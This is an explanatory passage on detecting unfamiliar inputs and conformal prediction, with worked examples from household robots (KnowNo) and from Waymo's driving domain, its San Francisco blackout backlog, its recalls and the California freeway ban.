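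One common score uses the features $z$ that a network computes from the input. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of those features over the training data, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$s(x)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

For uncorrelated features with variance 1, this is the sum of the squared differences from the mean. A simpler score is the highest probability that a classifier assigns to any class. But a classifier that has learned to label everything on a grey table a mug will give "mug" a high probability for a kettle there.

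The distance counts every feature, including those that don't affect which action is right. Suppose there are 40 independent Gaussian features and only one matters. The table compares a detector that uses all 40 with one that uses only the relevant feature, when both have a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs.

| Change in use | Alarms with all 40 features | Alarms with the relevant feature only |
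|---|---|---|
| Relevant feature shifts by 3 standard deviations | 25% | 85% |
| Each irrelevant feature shifts by 0.5 | 27% | 5% |
| Each irrelevant feature shifts by 1 | 95% | 5% |

The first detector almost always flags a harmless kitchen in which everything looks slightly different, but it usually misses a large change in the one feature that matters. The second detector is much better, but engineers can build it only if they already know which feature matters.

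False alarms can also far outnumber real ones when dangerous inputs are rare. If one input in 1,000 is dangerous, even the second detector raises about 50 false alarms for each real one, and the people who respond to them may soon stop paying attention.

### Whether a system can learn to detect the unfamiliar

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several theorems about cases in which no method can learn to detect unfamiliar classes reliably. Detection is difficult because the training data contain only familiar inputs. A useful detector has to accept new inputs that resemble them, but an unfamiliar input may resemble them too. For example, a mug full of hot coffee can look much like an empty one from the side. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about what may appear, such as that unfamiliar inputs lie well away from the training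 data.

Detectors can still be useful despite the theorems. Fang, Li and Liu note that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive if uniform learnability, which requires one number of examples that is enough in every case, is relaxed to non-uniform learnability, which lets the number depend on the case. Engineers who don't know which case they face may then be unable to tell when they have enough data.

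### Sets of answers with a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The engineers set aside $n$ labelled examples that the model did not train on, known as calibration data. They give each example a score that is high when the model fits the right answer badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave that answer. If $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, the cutoff $\hat q$ is the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. For a new input, the set is

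$$C(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le\hat q\}$$

With 99 calibration examples and $\alpha=0.1$, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the cutoff. This works for any model, although a poor one produces larger sets.

The argument fails if the new example comes from a different distribution than the calibration examples. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a case with two kinds of input. If the kind with lower scores is more common in calibration than in use, the cutoff is too low. Suppose the right action's score is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 in even light, and between 0 and 1 in low sun. If 90% of the calibration examples have even light, the cutoff is about 0.47. The set contains the right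 action 95% of the time in even light but only 47% of the time in low sun. In the west-facing kitchen, where half of the washing-up happens at sunset, the average is 71%, below the 90% target.

Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct this with importance weights $w(x)$, here taken relative to the calibration data. Each calibration score gets the share

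$$p_i(x)=\frac{w(x_i)}{w(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)}$$

The new cutoff is the lowest score at which these shares add up to at least $1-\alpha$. The new input also takes up a share, and the method treats its score as infinite. In the example, an observation in low sun has nine times the weight of one in even light. The cutoff rises to 0.8 and the average returns to 90%, with 100% in even light and 80% in low sun. The guarantee applies only to the average, so it can hide a weak group, as a benchmark score can.

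If an input is far more common in use than in calibration, its share of the total weight can exceed $\alpha$. No finite cutoff is then high enough, so the set contains every possible answer. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 99 calibration weights that average 1, this happens when the new input's weight is above 11. A set of all the answers is a useful warning, but the method can give it only where the weight is defined. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the usual assumption that any condition met in use was also possible in the calibration data, and a stranger's kitchen may violate it.

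*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which makes the true coverage less predictable. The standard deviation of a 90% set's coverage across calibration samples is about one percentage point with 1,000 equally weighted examples and about four points with 50. In the earlier example with 40 shifted variables, 10,000 weighted examples were equivalent to less than one equally weighted example.

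### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a question. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model proposes several possible next actions, and a cutoff set by conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones. The robot carries out the remaining action if there is only one, and asks a person if there are more. The method is also designed to keep the set of remaining actions small, so that the robot asks no more often than it has to.

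With a cutoff of 0.8, for example, the robot keeps every action to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. Asked to clear away the mug, the model might give 55% to the sink, 30% to the dishwasher and 15% to the cupboard. The robot then asks whether the mug goes in the sink or the dishwasher, and the owner's answer tells it a house rule that it couldn't learn from its camera. But if the model gives the sink 97%, the robot puts the mug there without asking. A 90% guarantee still allows the robot to make some mistakes this way, and the guarantee applies only if the calibration data include homes like this one.

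The guarantee must also cover the whole job. If each of ten steps has an independent 90% chance that its set contains the right action, all ten sets will contain the right action only 35% of the time. Engineers who want 90% for the whole job have to calibrate on complete jobs or require a much higher probability at each step, which leads to larger sets and more questions.

### Listing the conditions in advance

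A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may run, such as area, road type and weather. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety classes Waymo's cars as Level 4, which means they drive without human supervision under certain conditions. Level 5 cars, which don't exist yet, would do so under all conditions.

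The list affects both testing and business plans. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires a company to complete at least 50,000 test miles throughout the intended domain before it can deploy driverless cars there. An event that happens once in a million miles would probably not occur in 50,000 miles of testing. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) notes that both companies have concentrated on the Sunbelt, the warm southern part of the United States, and that Waymo's northernmost service area is in Denver.

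Within its domain, Waymo has a strong safety record. IIHS studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and estimated that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's own figures cover 271 million miles up to June 2026. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, they show 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three where human drivers would have had about 58.

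These comparisons cover the places where the cars run. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, it rarely snows in the areas covered, and the method can't adjust for some differences, such as the time of day. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that aggregate figures can play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

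### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service in the area.

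Asking for help can fail in this way when there are only enough staff for the ordinary rate of requests and many cars run into trouble at once. In an invented example, 1,000 cars each send one request every ten hours and each answer takes a minute, so fewer than two members of staff are busy on average. If a power cut makes each car ask every ten minutes, 100 are busy. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the real power cut also disrupted mobile networks. The event that causes the requests can therefore also cut the cars off from the staff who answer them.

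According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a second-hand account of a *Fast Company* investigation, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times on the day the traffic lights went out. People had to move about 60 of the cars by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Counts of injury crashes don't include these stops or the ambulance's delay.

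Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This reduces the number of questions by letting the cars handle more situations alone, but it relies on them being right more often than Waymo assumed when it designed the original, more cautious behaviour.

### Failures in familiar conditions

Detecting unfamiliar inputs would not have prevented Waymo's trouble with school buses, because school buses are common where its cars operate. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo reported that its cars slowed or stopped for buses with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. The software had a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 update changed how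 the software predicted what other road users would do, and it began to treat a waiting car as blocking the bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault, and it finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025.

The school district in Austin documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to narrow the domain by keeping driverless cars off the road when pupils were travelling to and from school. The district says Waymo refused, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

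In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* describes a fault that could make the cars slow down for standing water on faster roads without stopping. The software responded to the hazard, but with the wrong action. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy. It still paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

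Freeways have been harder for Waymo, which began offering freeway rides in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area, and the company stopped freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars failed to recognise construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The cars began returning to freeways in late July, after a software update.

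On 5 November, three cars entered another construction closure, and the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo halted its freeway service in other states too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions until something briefly obstructed the officer.

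The safety comparison did not reveal the freeway problem because it excluded freeways. Restricting a system to a mapped area also doesn't keep conditions there constant. During the power cut in San Francisco, the roads were the same, but the lights, the traffic and the availability of help had changed.

### What a narrower domain costs

Suppose that 2% of a self-driving car company's trips involve unusual conditions, and that its cars fail on one in 100 of those trips and one in 10,000 of the others. Overall, they fail on 298 trips per million. If the company could cancel every unusual trip, it would run 2% fewer trips and the failure rate would fall by about two-thirds, to 100 per million. If it could recognise and cancel only half of the unusual trips, the rate would be 200 per million.

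Restrictions therefore work best for conditions that the company can identify without relying on the car to recognise them. The company can use weather forecasts to keep cars away from a storm, and could use school timetables to keep them away from school buses. Police traffic breaks are unscheduled, so a car may meet one mid-trip. California's ban covered whole freeways, most of which had no construction at any given time, because Waymo had not shown that its cars could reliably recognise construction zones.

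Waymo continued to provide over half a million trips a week on surface streets after the ban. Two weeks before the ban, Lambert (2026) had reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company was expanding its service area, so a company can widen its domain in one respect while narrowing it in another.

Restricting where a system operates works less well for household robots than for cars. A carmaker can map a city once and run thousands of cars there, but every home has its own layout and rules. A robot restricted to kitchens like its laboratory would be useless to most buyers. It could instead do a narrower range of jobs, moving only the dishes it recognises, because a mug left on the counter does far less harm than a car stopped at a junction. The owner would have to put away the other dishes.
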